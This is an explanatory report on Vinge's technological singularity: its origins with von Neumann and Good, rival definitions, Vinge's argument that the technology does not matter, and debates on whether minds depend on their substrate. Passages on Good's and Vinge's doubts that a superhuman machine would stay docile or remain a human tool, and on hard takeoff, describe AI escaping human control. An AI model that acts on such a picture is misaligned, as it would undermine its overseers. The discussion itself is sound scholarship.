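# The technological singularity as runaway growth of intelligence, and whether the technology behind it matters

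## What the singularity is and who proposed it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition that begins when technology produces greater-than-human intelligence, which then produces further gains in intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, named the idea and gave it its best-known form in a 1983 magazine piece and a 1993 essay. Other writers use the word for any very fast technological change, or for a date beyond which nobody can forecast.

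Vinge thought the transition might come through computers, networks, closer links between people and machines, or biology. He defined it by its result, greater-than-human intelligence, rather than by the technology that produces it, though he expected some routes to be harder or slower than others. His position raises the questions of whether intelligence can grow in this way, with each gain helping to bring about the next, and whether it matters what it grows in.

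In this report, mentation means mental activity of any kind, in any material. It includes both performance, such as solving a problem or designing a machine, and conscious experience. A system might conceivably have the first without the second. The substrate is the physical material in which thinking takes place, such as neurons or silicon chips. A route is a way of reaching greater-than-human intelligence. Different routes can share a substrate. Genetic selection and brain implants both build on neurons, while an AI program and a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain could run on the same chips.

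### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. As x shrinks towards zero from above, 1/x grows without bound, and at zero it has no value. A function can also have a singularity where it stays finite. The graph of |x|, the size of a number without its sign, has a corner at zero, where the slope jumps from −1 to +1, so the function has no derivative there.

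Physicists use the word "singularity" for a place where a theory breaks down. One example is the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give infinite density and curvature, so they yield no usable prediction. An event horizon surrounds the centre, and no light or other signal can escape from inside it.

In slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) took the idea of a loss of some regularity from mathematics, adding that nothing has to become infinite. From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, explained the mathematical term as implying infinity but expected real growth rates to stay finite. The physics metaphor is loose in one respect, because a black hole's event horizon, not the singularity behind it, blocks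 an outside observer's view. People who care mostly about unpredictability tend to talk of a horizon instead.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological progress goes back to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how accelerating technology and changes in human life seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The words are Ulam's summary, although Kurzweil prints them as von Neumann's own. Ulam did not explain the phrase, and his sentence does not mention minds greater than human ones. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function of complex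 numbers takes nearly every possible value, over and over. It is not known whether von Neumann had this meaning in mind.

In the magazine article *Can we survive technology*, von Neumann (1955) observed that faster technology had widened the area that large operations affect more than it had shortened the time they take, because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. This expansion stops when it reaches the size of the Earth, and he thought it was close to doing so, with nuclear weapons as the most acute symptom. He foresaw a geographical and political crisis. In Vinge's singularity, von Neumann's premise fails because human reaction times no longer set the pace once something quicker or cleverer than an unaided human does the thinking.

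The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied that step in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

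Much of the argument's force comes from defining the machine as better than people at everything intellectual, which includes designing machines. The definition does not show that anyone can build the first such machine, or that each improvement will be as easy as the last. Good spent most of his paper on how to build the first one, offering a theory, which he called speculative, of how the brain stores and recalls meaning. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied, without giving a calculation, that if such a machine were possible, one costing twice as much could probably reach ultraintelligence.

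Good expected the machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, but allowed that early builders might use DNA. He thought that until the machine arrived, the best intellectual work would probably come from people and computers working very closely together.

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to an interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. He published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then go through a change as "impenetrable" as the middle of a black hole. He thought science-fiction writers already felt the effect, since an author who wanted to set a story in an intelligible world more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between.

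Vinge gave the full statement ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared the approaching change to the rise of human life on Earth and said it would happen because technology would create entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He argued that progress speeds up when such entities drive it, and that there is no evident reason why they should not create still more intelligent entities in still less time. He supported this with an analogy. Natural selection tries out solutions in the world itself, over many lives and generations. Humans can try them out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from humans as radically as humans differ from other animals. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came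 before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote; without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Good wrote about a machine, but Vinge counted any greater-than-human intelligence, including an enhanced human or a network of people and computers. He used the term intelligence amplification (IA) for raising human intelligence through computers, interfaces and networks, as opposed to building a separate AI. He also doubted that Good's machine would be docile, and thought it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

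Vinge's definition doesn't specify how fast the transition would be or what "greater" means. In his 2005 slides, he separated a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have no clear beginning or end, from a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than 100 hours. He used "weakly superhuman" for a human-like mind that only runs faster, and "strongly superhuman" for a mind that is better in kind.

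### Rival definitions

By the 2000s the word had so many uses that people began to catalogue them. *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) lists accelerating change, self-improving technology, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence and the prediction horizon, among others. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted most of the discussion into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The community site LessWrong's page *Singularity* attributes these to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. This is a little unfair to Vinge, whose 1993 essay contains Good's feedback argument as well as the horizon. The same page notes that people with genetic changes or computer-augmented brains might also produce an intelligence explosion.

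In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil based his version of the singularity on the claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade, because each generation of tools helps to make the next. At that pace, a century would bring nearly 15,000 years of progress at the starting rate. Kurzweil estimated about 20,000 years for the twenty-first century because he thought the acceleration was itself increasing. He defined the singularity as "technological change so rapid and so profound" that it ruptures human history. He also described superhuman intelligence emerging as people merge with their machines, but his definition is based on the rate of change.

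That makes the singularity hard to locate. An exponential curve has no special point, and redrawing the graph at another scale moves its "nearly vertical" part. Kurzweil partly accepted this, saying that the break would exist only from the limited viewpoint of present-day humans. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, but also described the transition as one exponential curve without a single decisive tipping point. A follower of Kurzweil could accept that description, but a follower of Vinge would first want to know whether greater-than-human intelligence existed and was producing more of itself.

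The schools also conflict over whether the future can be forecast. In the strong form of accelerating change that Yudkowsky describes, technology follows smooth curves that forecasters can extend. People who define the singularity as a prediction horizon say that forecasting fails at the point of greatest interest.

### Does the future become unknowable?

This last claim drew the sharpest criticism. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, because he thought conversations about the idea ranged too widely to test it. Thirteen people commented, and Vinge replied.

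One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguished three claims in Vinge's use of the word "singularity". He called them Verticality, the claim that progress would become extremely fast; Superintelligence, the claim that minds greater than human ones would come into existence; and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition. If superintelligence arrived and progress became very fast, but people could foresee a good deal of what followed, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one about which Vinge was partly wrong. Bostrom called the question purely verbal, but thought that people who left it unsettled would talk past one another.

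Bostrom thought Unpredictability was a bad choice for a defining feature. Taken strictly, it means that nobody can know much about the world after the transition, so nobody has a reason to steer towards a good outcome, since no present action has foreseeable effects there. He also doubted that it was true. If people build the first superintelligence, they may be able to shape its values, and a very capable agent will tend to make the world fit its values, so anyone who knows those values knows something about the outcome. This argument depends on how well the builders control what they build, and Bostrom granted that they might instil the wrong values by mistake.

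Hanson disputed Vinge's suggestion that humans would understand post-humans about as well as goldfish understand humans. He argued that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, while humans can and have sciences of mind and computation that apply to minds much more capable than their own. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many able people, and he asked Vinge to disavow it.

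Hanson's point is a strong argument against the claim that humans could understand nothing, but a weaker argument that they could predict what will happen. A chess beginner can follow a master's game once someone explains it, but could not have predicted the moves. The beginner can still confidently predict who will win, and this less detailed knowledge is enough for Bostrom's purpose.

Vinge told Hanson that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He could imagine a superhuman being whose top-level awareness was not much deeper than a person's, and whose advantage came from the large amount of unconscious work beneath it. In *Singularity*, a message to the discussion, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued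 technical progress, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is much milder than "impenetrable", the word he used in 1983. It also makes unpredictability a consequence of superhuman intelligence, so a critic can dispute the unpredictability without disputing that the singularity will happen.

### A test case: nanotechnology without superintelligence

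Bostrom considered a case in which engineers learn to build almost anything atom by atom, but nobody creates a mind greater than a human one. This would be a singularity under some definitions but not others. He expected technological progress to be very fast by the standards of the time, but he did not think there would be a singularity, because human designers would still face enormous problems in working out what to build, and several years would probably pass before the new method made most goods. Vinge agreed, and thought the tools and the design problems would grow so complex that progress as a whole would level off.

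Kurzweil's wording could lead to the opposite verdict, if the change were rapid and deep enough to break with earlier history. Ulam's sentence could too, if it is taken as the definition, since atom-by-atom manufacturing might well end human affairs as people had known them. If the singularity is defined as a prediction horizon, the answer would depend on how much people could foresee at the time.

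Bostrom also considered the reverse case, superintelligence without nanotechnology. He thought there might still be a singularity, even if the most extreme possibilities, such as turning the Earth into a giant computer within days, did not happen.

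## Vinge's argument that the technology does not matter

In a 1983 *Omni* op-ed, Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligences in a sentence, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, that mentions neither computers nor biology. In 1998 he reduced his position to two points, neither of which names a technology.

The definition leaves the technology open, but Vinge needs an argument to show that the technology is unimportant. People also define war without mentioning weapons, and it still matters whether the two sides have spears or hydrogen bombs.

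Vinge did not always leave open which technology would cause the singularity. *Singular Visionary*, by Wired's executive editor Kevin Kelly (1995), records a version that Vinge himself called very narrow: if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to machines smarter than any human. *Non-Singularity scenarios*, the writer Stewart Brand's summary of a talk Vinge gave in 2007, also describes AI as driving the transformation. The broad version, in which many technologies could cause the singularity, comes from Vinge's 1993 essay and from talks he gave between 2005 and 2010.

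### The argument in steps

Vinge never numbered his premises, but the 1993 essay contains the material for an argument like this:

1. Several different technologies could produce greater-than-human intelligence.
2. If technical progress continues, at least one of them will.
3. Greater-than-human intelligence speeds up progress, including progress in making still more intelligent minds, whatever technology produced it.
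4. The minds that come out of this process will be so unlike human ones that their world will be strange to us, whatever technology produced them.
5. It therefore makes little difference which technology comes first.

The argument relies on the number of candidate technologies to conclude that at least one will succeed. This works well only if the candidates would fail for different reasons, because a single shared obstacle could stop them all.

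The third premise depends on what "greater" means. In 1993, Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. If scoring that well were enough, the singularity would already have begun. Runaway growth requires an intelligence skilled enough at making minds to improve on the technology that produced it, or on some other technology for making minds. A drug that gave everyone a perfect memory might count as raising human intelligence but do little to help people design better drugs.

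Vinge's argument is much stronger if intelligence gained through one technology can be used to improve another. An engineer with an enhanced brain could build better computers, for example, and Vinge expected advances in AI to find uses in intelligence amplification (IA), and the reverse. If intelligence gained by one route is applied to whichever route is most productive at the time, the starting point matters less and less as the process goes on. Vinge did not say this explicitly, but it is probably the best case for calling the technology unimportant. However, the starting technology then becomes unimportant only because a later one is decisive. In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) seems to have accepted something like this. He wrote that biological life "doesn't have legs" as a way of carrying intelligence further. He also thought that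 in a network of people and machines, the machines had far more room to grow than a few billion humans did.

The small leap that Vinge described to Kelly applies only to AI. The hard part of building an AI may be reaching the human level, after which its builders can add hardware or speed. People who work on biology or interfaces start at the human level, so all of their difficulty lies beyond it. The leap is disputed even for AI. The philosopher Max More, another of Hanson's commentators, found human-level AI fairly plausible but superintelligence much more remote. Vinge replied that most people had the opposite difficulty, and went on to discuss why human-level AI might never arrive.

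The conclusion that the technology makes little difference can also mean several things. One is a claim about likelihood, that a singularity will probably happen because any one technology is enough. Another is a claim about results, that the world afterwards will be the same whichever technology brings it about. A third is a claim about speed and safety, that every route is equally fast and equally dangerous. Someone can accept the claim about likelihood and still prefer a safer route. In his writings from 1993 to 2010, Vinge held the claim about likelihood and relied on it more as time went on. He also held a loose form of the claim about results, but not the claim about speed and safety.

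### The list of routes and its revisions

In 1993 Vinge listed four ways science might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users could reasonably be called superhuman. Biologists might improve the natural human intellect. Vinge remarked in passing that having several ways was "another reason for having confidence" that such intelligence would be created.

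The list changed over the following years. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) left out biology and added a new route, later called Digital Gaia, in which very large numbers of small processors are built into everyday objects and communicate with one another. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005) kept this route and brought biology back as a branch of IA, a term Vinge had used in 1993 for networks and interfaces. He also said that the exact form of the change was unclear because several were plausible.

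By 2008 the list had five entries. *The Singularity* (Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues, 2008), a special report for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, included an essay in which Vinge expected the singularity to come through some combination of them. In 2010 the list again had no separate entry for biology.

| Version of the list | AI | People and networks | Interfaces | Biology | Networked devices |
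|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 essay | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| April 2005 talk | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| September 2005 talk | yes | yes | yes | yes, under IA | yes |
| 2008 essay | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2010 talk | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Vinge never lists whole brain emulation, running a detailed computer model of a particular brain, as a separate route. In 2010 he mentioned "mind uploads" only as one of the human-centred possibilities that enthusiasts had concentrated on, which he thought were a small part of what was coming.

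### Does having several routes make a singularity likely?

In the 2010 talk, Vinge called the breadth of relevant projects "one of the strongest arguments for the likelihood of the Singularity". He estimated that his four paths involved hundreds of thousands of serious researchers, many of whom did not know they were part of the enterprise.

In the 1993 essay, however, Vinge wrote that the first three of his four means depended in large part on improvements in computer hardware, and he based his forecast of a singularity within thirty years largely on the hardware trend. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints the essay with notes he wrote in 2003, one of which adds that biology also depends on hardware, though indirectly. The 2008 essay explains that biologists need computers to analyse their data. All four routes therefore share at least one possible cause of failure.

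Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of four routes has a 30% chance of success. Vinge gave no probabilities for the separate routes. If the routes are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chances of the others, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%.

Now suppose that there is a 50% chance that hardware keeps improving. If it does, each route has a 60% chance of success, and if it does not, every route fails. Each route taken alone still has a 30% chance, because half of 60% is 30%. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now

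0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴) = 0.5 × 0.974 ≈ 0.49, or 49%.

Adding more routes that need the same hardware barely raises the chance of at least one success. With three such routes at 30% each, that chance is about 47%. A fourth raises it to 49%, and ten would still leave it just under 50%, compared with 97% for ten independent routes at 30% each. Adding a biological route to the original three would raise the chance to 63%, because that route would have its own independent 30% chance and would not need the hardware.

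The note that Vinge added about biology in 2003 therefore weakens the argument from numbers more than its length suggests, though how much depends on what "indirect" means. Biologists could probably go on selecting embryos or testing drugs with the computers they already had, but it would be harder to build an AI that needed a thousand times more computing power than anyone could supply. Digital Gaia, which Vinge added to the list in 2005, consists entirely of chips. He dropped biology, the route with the best claim to independence, in April 2005 and dismissed it in 2010. The list became longer but less varied, and a longer list helps the argument only if its routes are varied.

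Vinge reasoned similarly about computers themselves. In the April 2005 talk, he doubted that software alone would ever cause a complete failure of the world's computers, as long as people used many different programs. He worried more about semiconductor parts, which are everywhere and much alike, so a single cause, such as an electromagnetic pulse, could disable them together. He called semiconductor technology "the single failure point". He was thinking about the collapse of civilisation, but most of his routes to the singularity depend on the same parts.

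### What else could stop every route

A dependence on hardware is less worrying if the hardware needs little further improvement, but in 1993 nobody knew how much it needed. Vinge described a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation had held the year before. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of 1,000 of it. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a factor of 1,000 takes about 15 years and a factor of ten billion about 50.

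If the neurons did turn out to be that powerful, Vinge wrote, "we might never see a Singularity". He thought the same would follow if John Searle or Roger Penrose were right that no computer program could amount to a mind. This is surprising, because Vinge had listed four routes, and neither possibility would prevent people from improving brains. His reason was that hardware designers would eventually need machines to take over the design work. Without them, the work would grow too complex and hardware progress would level off. On this view, a failure of AI would stall hardware, which would hold back the other routes too, so the routes depend on each other more than the list suggests.

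By 2008 Vinge had a different answer to this kind of worry. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had suggested that computation might be the wrong way to understand what a brain does. Vinge accepted that a deep mistake about the nature of thought could be fatal to the idea of a singularity, but replied that the research covered much more than formal computation. This is a fair use of the argument from numbers, because a mistaken theory of thought would not stop biologists or interface designers. However, the reply does not fit easily with what he conceded in 1993.

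In his 2003 notes, Vinge said that the essay had missed the strongest objection to the singularity, which is that people might build powerful enough hardware and still be unable to organise it into anything superhuman. He proposed a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Under this law, increasing hardware power from a million to a billion times that of some starting machine would raise the software's maximum effectiveness by only 50%, because the base-10 logarithm goes from 6 to 9. The law would limit AI, networks, interfaces and Digital Gaia alike.

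Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted in 1998 that he had given no way of measuring the effectiveness of software. But he did suggest watching how people built large systems. If they went on using conventional software engineering, he would bet on the law. If they began to get the performance they wanted from less predictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought the singularity was likely. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which developers train on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so Vinge's test points away from the stalled future.

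Having several routes still matters, even though they share causes of failure. In 1998 Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years. In the example with shared hardware, the chance of at least one success is about 97% if the hardware keeps improving. Having several routes is therefore a strong reason to expect a singularity if progress continues, but a much weaker reason to expect one without assuming that it will. By 2010 Vinge could point out that the fastest computers performed more than 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which kept the hardware on Moravec's projected path and removed some of the doubt about whether progress would continue.

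Routes can also help one another before any of them succeeds. Better AI tools may speed up research on the brain, and better knowledge of the brain may help AI designers. If so, an estimate that treats the routes as independent will be too low. But the same links mean that a setback in one field slows the others, which would make the estimate too high, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

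### Do all the routes lead to the same result?

Vinge comes closest to this claim near the end of his 1993 essay. He imagined the best case he could, in which humans become their own successors and treat those who stay behind kindly. He still found the result "essentially strange and different", however cleverly and benignly people brought it about.

Vinge's reasons concerned the structure of minds. Strongly superhuman entities could communicate at many speeds, some far beyond speech or writing. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. But these abilities depend on the technology. A program can copy itself, and a closely connected network might pool its members' thoughts. A person with better genes still has one brain and talks at the usual speed. Vinge could reply that such people would soon build or join something with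 the other abilities, so every route would lead to the most productive one. Without that step, only some routes produce the features that make the outcome strange.

The inference also has a gap. Even if every route to the singularity led to a world that would be strange to us, different routes could lead to different worlds. Humans might survive in one and not in another, and Vinge, who listed physical extinction as one possibility, certainly cared about the difference. He said in 2010 that people knew no more than before about life after the singularity, because its top players would be beyond human understanding. That is a reason to think we cannot compare the routes, but it does not show that they lead to the same outcome.

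The result could be strange to those left behind and still make a good deal of sense to those who take part. In the 2001 interview that the Historical Dictionary quotes, Vinge said that the world would become in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us". This fits a separate AI very well but IA less well, since people with enhanced minds would supply some of the impetus themselves. Vinge noted in 2010 that many enthusiasts found IA comforting because the singularity might look as clear and manageable as earlier technological revolutions to someone who is getting smarter all the time.

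Different technologies might also produce different kinds of superhuman intelligence. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. By the same reasoning, if a technology only made human minds faster, they would do centuries of human-style work in a short time, but perhaps nothing that a human could not in principle follow. A technology that produced qualitatively better minds might lead to ideas beyond human understanding.

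By 2008 Vinge was describing the results of each route separately. He thought that if humanity and its networks together became a superhuman being, people might still argue over whether the singularity had happened. Digital Gaia would have an intelligence nothing like a human's, and it would be harder to deny because the everyday world would become palpably strange. In 2010 he introduced his list of paths by saying that each had "its special flavor and danger and promise".

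Vinge made a more important change in the same 2010 talk. He had long compared the singularity to the rise of humans among the animals, which suggests one kind of successor. He now preferred to compare it to the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex life emerged within a geologically short time, roughly 500 million years ago. He took seriously the possibility that most of the approaches would succeed, and asked whether every possible kind of mind would come into existence or whether the "first-movers" would block the rest. If the first kind of mind can keep others out, the technology that arrives first determines which minds exist. Vinge left the question open, but asking it suggests he was not convinced that every route leads to the same outcome.

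Vinge also suggested that machines might never overcome some of their deficiencies compared with living things, just as higher life cannot survive without much of the rest of the living world. He thought that even minds that no longer depended on other life should want to keep ordinary humans as a backup in case of disaster.

### Speed and safety

Vinge expected some routes to be easier and faster than others. In 1993 he thought it very likely that intelligence amplification (IA) was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because nature had already solved the hardest development problems in humans. Building on human abilities ought to be easier than first working out what people are and then making machines that are all of that. If he was right, a society that pursued only AI would take longer than necessary to reach superhuman intelligence.

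The speed of the transition mattered even more to Vinge. In the 2003 notes, he wrote that a hard takeoff would take a few hundred hours and a soft one would take decades, perhaps more than a century. He suggested that foresight and planning might make a difference only if the takeoff was soft, since a hard one would be more like an avalanche.

Part of Vinge's case for a hard takeoff depends on a particular technology. In a passage of the 2008 essay that Gizmodo reprinted, he illustrated how quickly malicious code can spread with the Slammer worm, which crossed the internet within minutes in 2003. Code can spread that fast because it copies itself onto machines that already exist. Genetic changes to human embryos would take much longer to have an effect, since the children need years to grow up. The other part of his case is an analogy that would apply to any technology. Early humans could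 change the world orders of magnitude faster than other animals, so minds equally far beyond humans might cause a similar runaway. Vinge also did not treat biology as inherently slow. His standard illustration of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's story *Blood Music*, in which the new intelligence arises in engineered cells.

Vinge connected softer takeoffs with other routes. In April 2005 he suggested that a transition through networked devices might take years and leave time to plan. In 2010 he thought that IA could proceed gradually, though he did not expect it to be especially safe if it came abruptly. Speed and danger therefore depend partly on the technology and partly on how people introduce it. Vinge had allowed for this in 1993, in the same essay in which he called the singularity inevitable. He wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that people were free to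 set the initial conditions so that events might unfold in ways "less inimical than others".

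## Whether thinking depends on what it is made of

Most of Vinge's routes require a mind, or a large part of one, to work in something other than living tissue. In 1993 he offered little argument that this is possible. He reported "general agreement that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates" at the 1992 Thinking Machines workshop, but pointed out that a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks" was unlikely to attract doubters.

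People who agree on whether thinking depends on what it is made of may be thinking of performance, conscious experience, or both. Evidence that a machine could have one is often no evidence that it could have the other.

### Performance and experience

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), defines intelligence by what a system can do and consciousness by whether there is something it is like to be the system. He treats the two as distinct in principle, though he allows that some kinds of intelligence may need consciousness. In 1950, Alan Turing similarly thought that consciousness was mysterious, but that nobody had to solve the mystery before asking whether machines could think.

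Simulating a process sometimes reproduces its result and sometimes doesn't. As Seth says, nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts the weather. But in *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor asks whether a simulated calculator adds numbers, and it plainly does. Performance is like addition, since a chess program that picks its moves in an unhuman way still wins the game. The dispute is over whether experience is more like addition or rain. No behavioural test could settle this, because a perfect simulation of a person would give the same answers whether or not it had experiences.

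### Functionalism and multiple realizability

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes, its effects, and how it interacts with other mental states. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury produces and that makes a creature flinch and want relief. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the view its classic form in 1967, arguing against the theory that pain is simply a certain physical state of the brain.

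Putnam argued mainly from multiple realizability, the idea that different physical states can play the same mental role. An octopus's brain is very different from a mammal's, but an octopus can presumably feel pain. If pain were a single physical and chemical state, that state would have to occur in mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and in any alien that could feel pain.

Putnam described an organism as a probabilistic automaton, which is defined by its possible states and the probability that each state, given each input, leads to each next state and output. In Kleiner's restatement in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, being able to feel pain means having the right kind of description as such an automaton, and certain sensory inputs then put the organism in pain. Putnam also required that no part of the organism have such a description of its own, to keep a swarm of bees from counting as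 one creature in pain.

The description leaves out the material, but this does not mean that any material will do. A knife can be made of steel, flint or glass, but not butter. Putnam's octopus example shows that the wiring can vary a good deal, but it is much weaker evidence that the material can, because an octopus also thinks with neurons.

Many people who argue that AI could be conscious hold a stronger view, computational functionalism, which says that the organisation that matters is a computation. Any computer that ran the right program would then have the corresponding mental state. A functionalist could reject this view, since the brain's organisation might depend on continuous electrical fields or exact timing, which a digital computer can only approximate.

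Functionalism is close to a truism about performance, since performance is what a system does, but it is a bold claim about experience, and Putnam himself later abandoned it.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) that experience, too, depends only on organisation. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) His principle is that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same experiences. To specify this organisation, one lists the system's components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs.

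Chalmers starts by assuming the opposite, that a silicon copy of him, called Robot, has the same organisation but no experience. He then imagines a series of systems that lead from him to Robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron, with converters that turn chemical and electrical signals into digital ones and back. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and exchange signals directly, so the converters between them are no longer needed. The replacement continues until no neurons are left. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so behaviour never changes.

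Experience is vivid at one end of the series and absent at the other, so it must either vanish suddenly or fade gradually. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would eliminate a whole field of experience. Chalmers thinks this would require a kind of jump in the laws of nature that we find nowhere else.

If the experience faded, there would be someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He is fully rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds this very implausible, so he concludes that the experience probably never faded, and that Robot is conscious. He offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

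Searle suggested a different outcome, in which the patient notices the loss but cannot report it. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could account for this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are having the thought.

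Mogensen (2025) gives a better reply in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, denying that experience must either vanish or fade. If admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replaced it with gold, one tiny piece at a time, it would never turn into a fainter Aristotle or another philosopher. At some stage it would simply become unclear whether it still counted as a bronze. If an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, the same could happen to Joe. It would be indeterminate whether he had the original vivid experience, but he would definitely not have a dimmer or different one. Nobody in the series would then be conscious and badly mistaken about their own experience.

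This reply depends on two assumptions. The first is that consciousness has borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to believe. The second is that parts of the brain's activity have experience only as parts of the whole. Otherwise someone could replace only the neurons for vision, and Joe would be blind without noticing. Mogensen defends both assumptions, and the gradual evolution of minds from single cells makes it hard to believe in a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious beings. Anyone who thinks that silicon cannot feel still has to answer the replacement argument, but they now have an option that is not absurd.

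Other critics doubt that anyone could make the chips. Godfrey-Smith (2016) argued in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that replacing living parts with non-living ones would inevitably change how the system works. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's point that nitric oxide, a signalling chemical, passes through cell membranes, so artificial neurons would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging molecules, which ties their signals to their metabolism.

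Evolved electronics can behave in the same way. In the 1990s the engineer Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure chips, and some of the resulting circuits worked only at a particular room temperature.

Chalmers can answer that his principle is only that a silicon duplicate would be conscious if it existed. The objection does not refute this, but it makes the principle less useful, since there may never be such a duplicate. The objection also does little to limit performance, because a machine need not copy every function of a neuron to do what a person does, just as a chess program need not copy a grandmaster. But Chalmers's principle covers only systems organised like a conscious one, so even if he is right, it does not follow that an AI with a different design has any experience.

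### The Chinese room

In 1980 Searle imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People outside pass in questions. He uses the rules to match the shapes of the characters and passes out more characters, which they read as fluent Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program deals only with the shapes of symbols, not their meanings.

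The usual answer is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook, work entirely in his head, and still not understand a word. Chalmers supports the answer with another replacement series. Tiny people take over the neurons' jobs one by one, then take over each other's jobs until a single worker does them all, keeping written records of every component's state. Chalmers expects that if the brain's organisation survives these changes, the experience will too, though it would not belong to the worker. This argument is only as strong as the original replacement argument, and it applies only to a rulebook that reproduces the organisation of a brain.

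In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumes from the start that the machine's answers are fluent. He also did not think that only neurons could understand. In his view, brains produce understanding through their causal powers, and whether some other chemistry has the same powers is an empirical question, like whether anything besides chlorophyll can carry out photosynthesis.

### Gödel's theorem and the proofs of 2026

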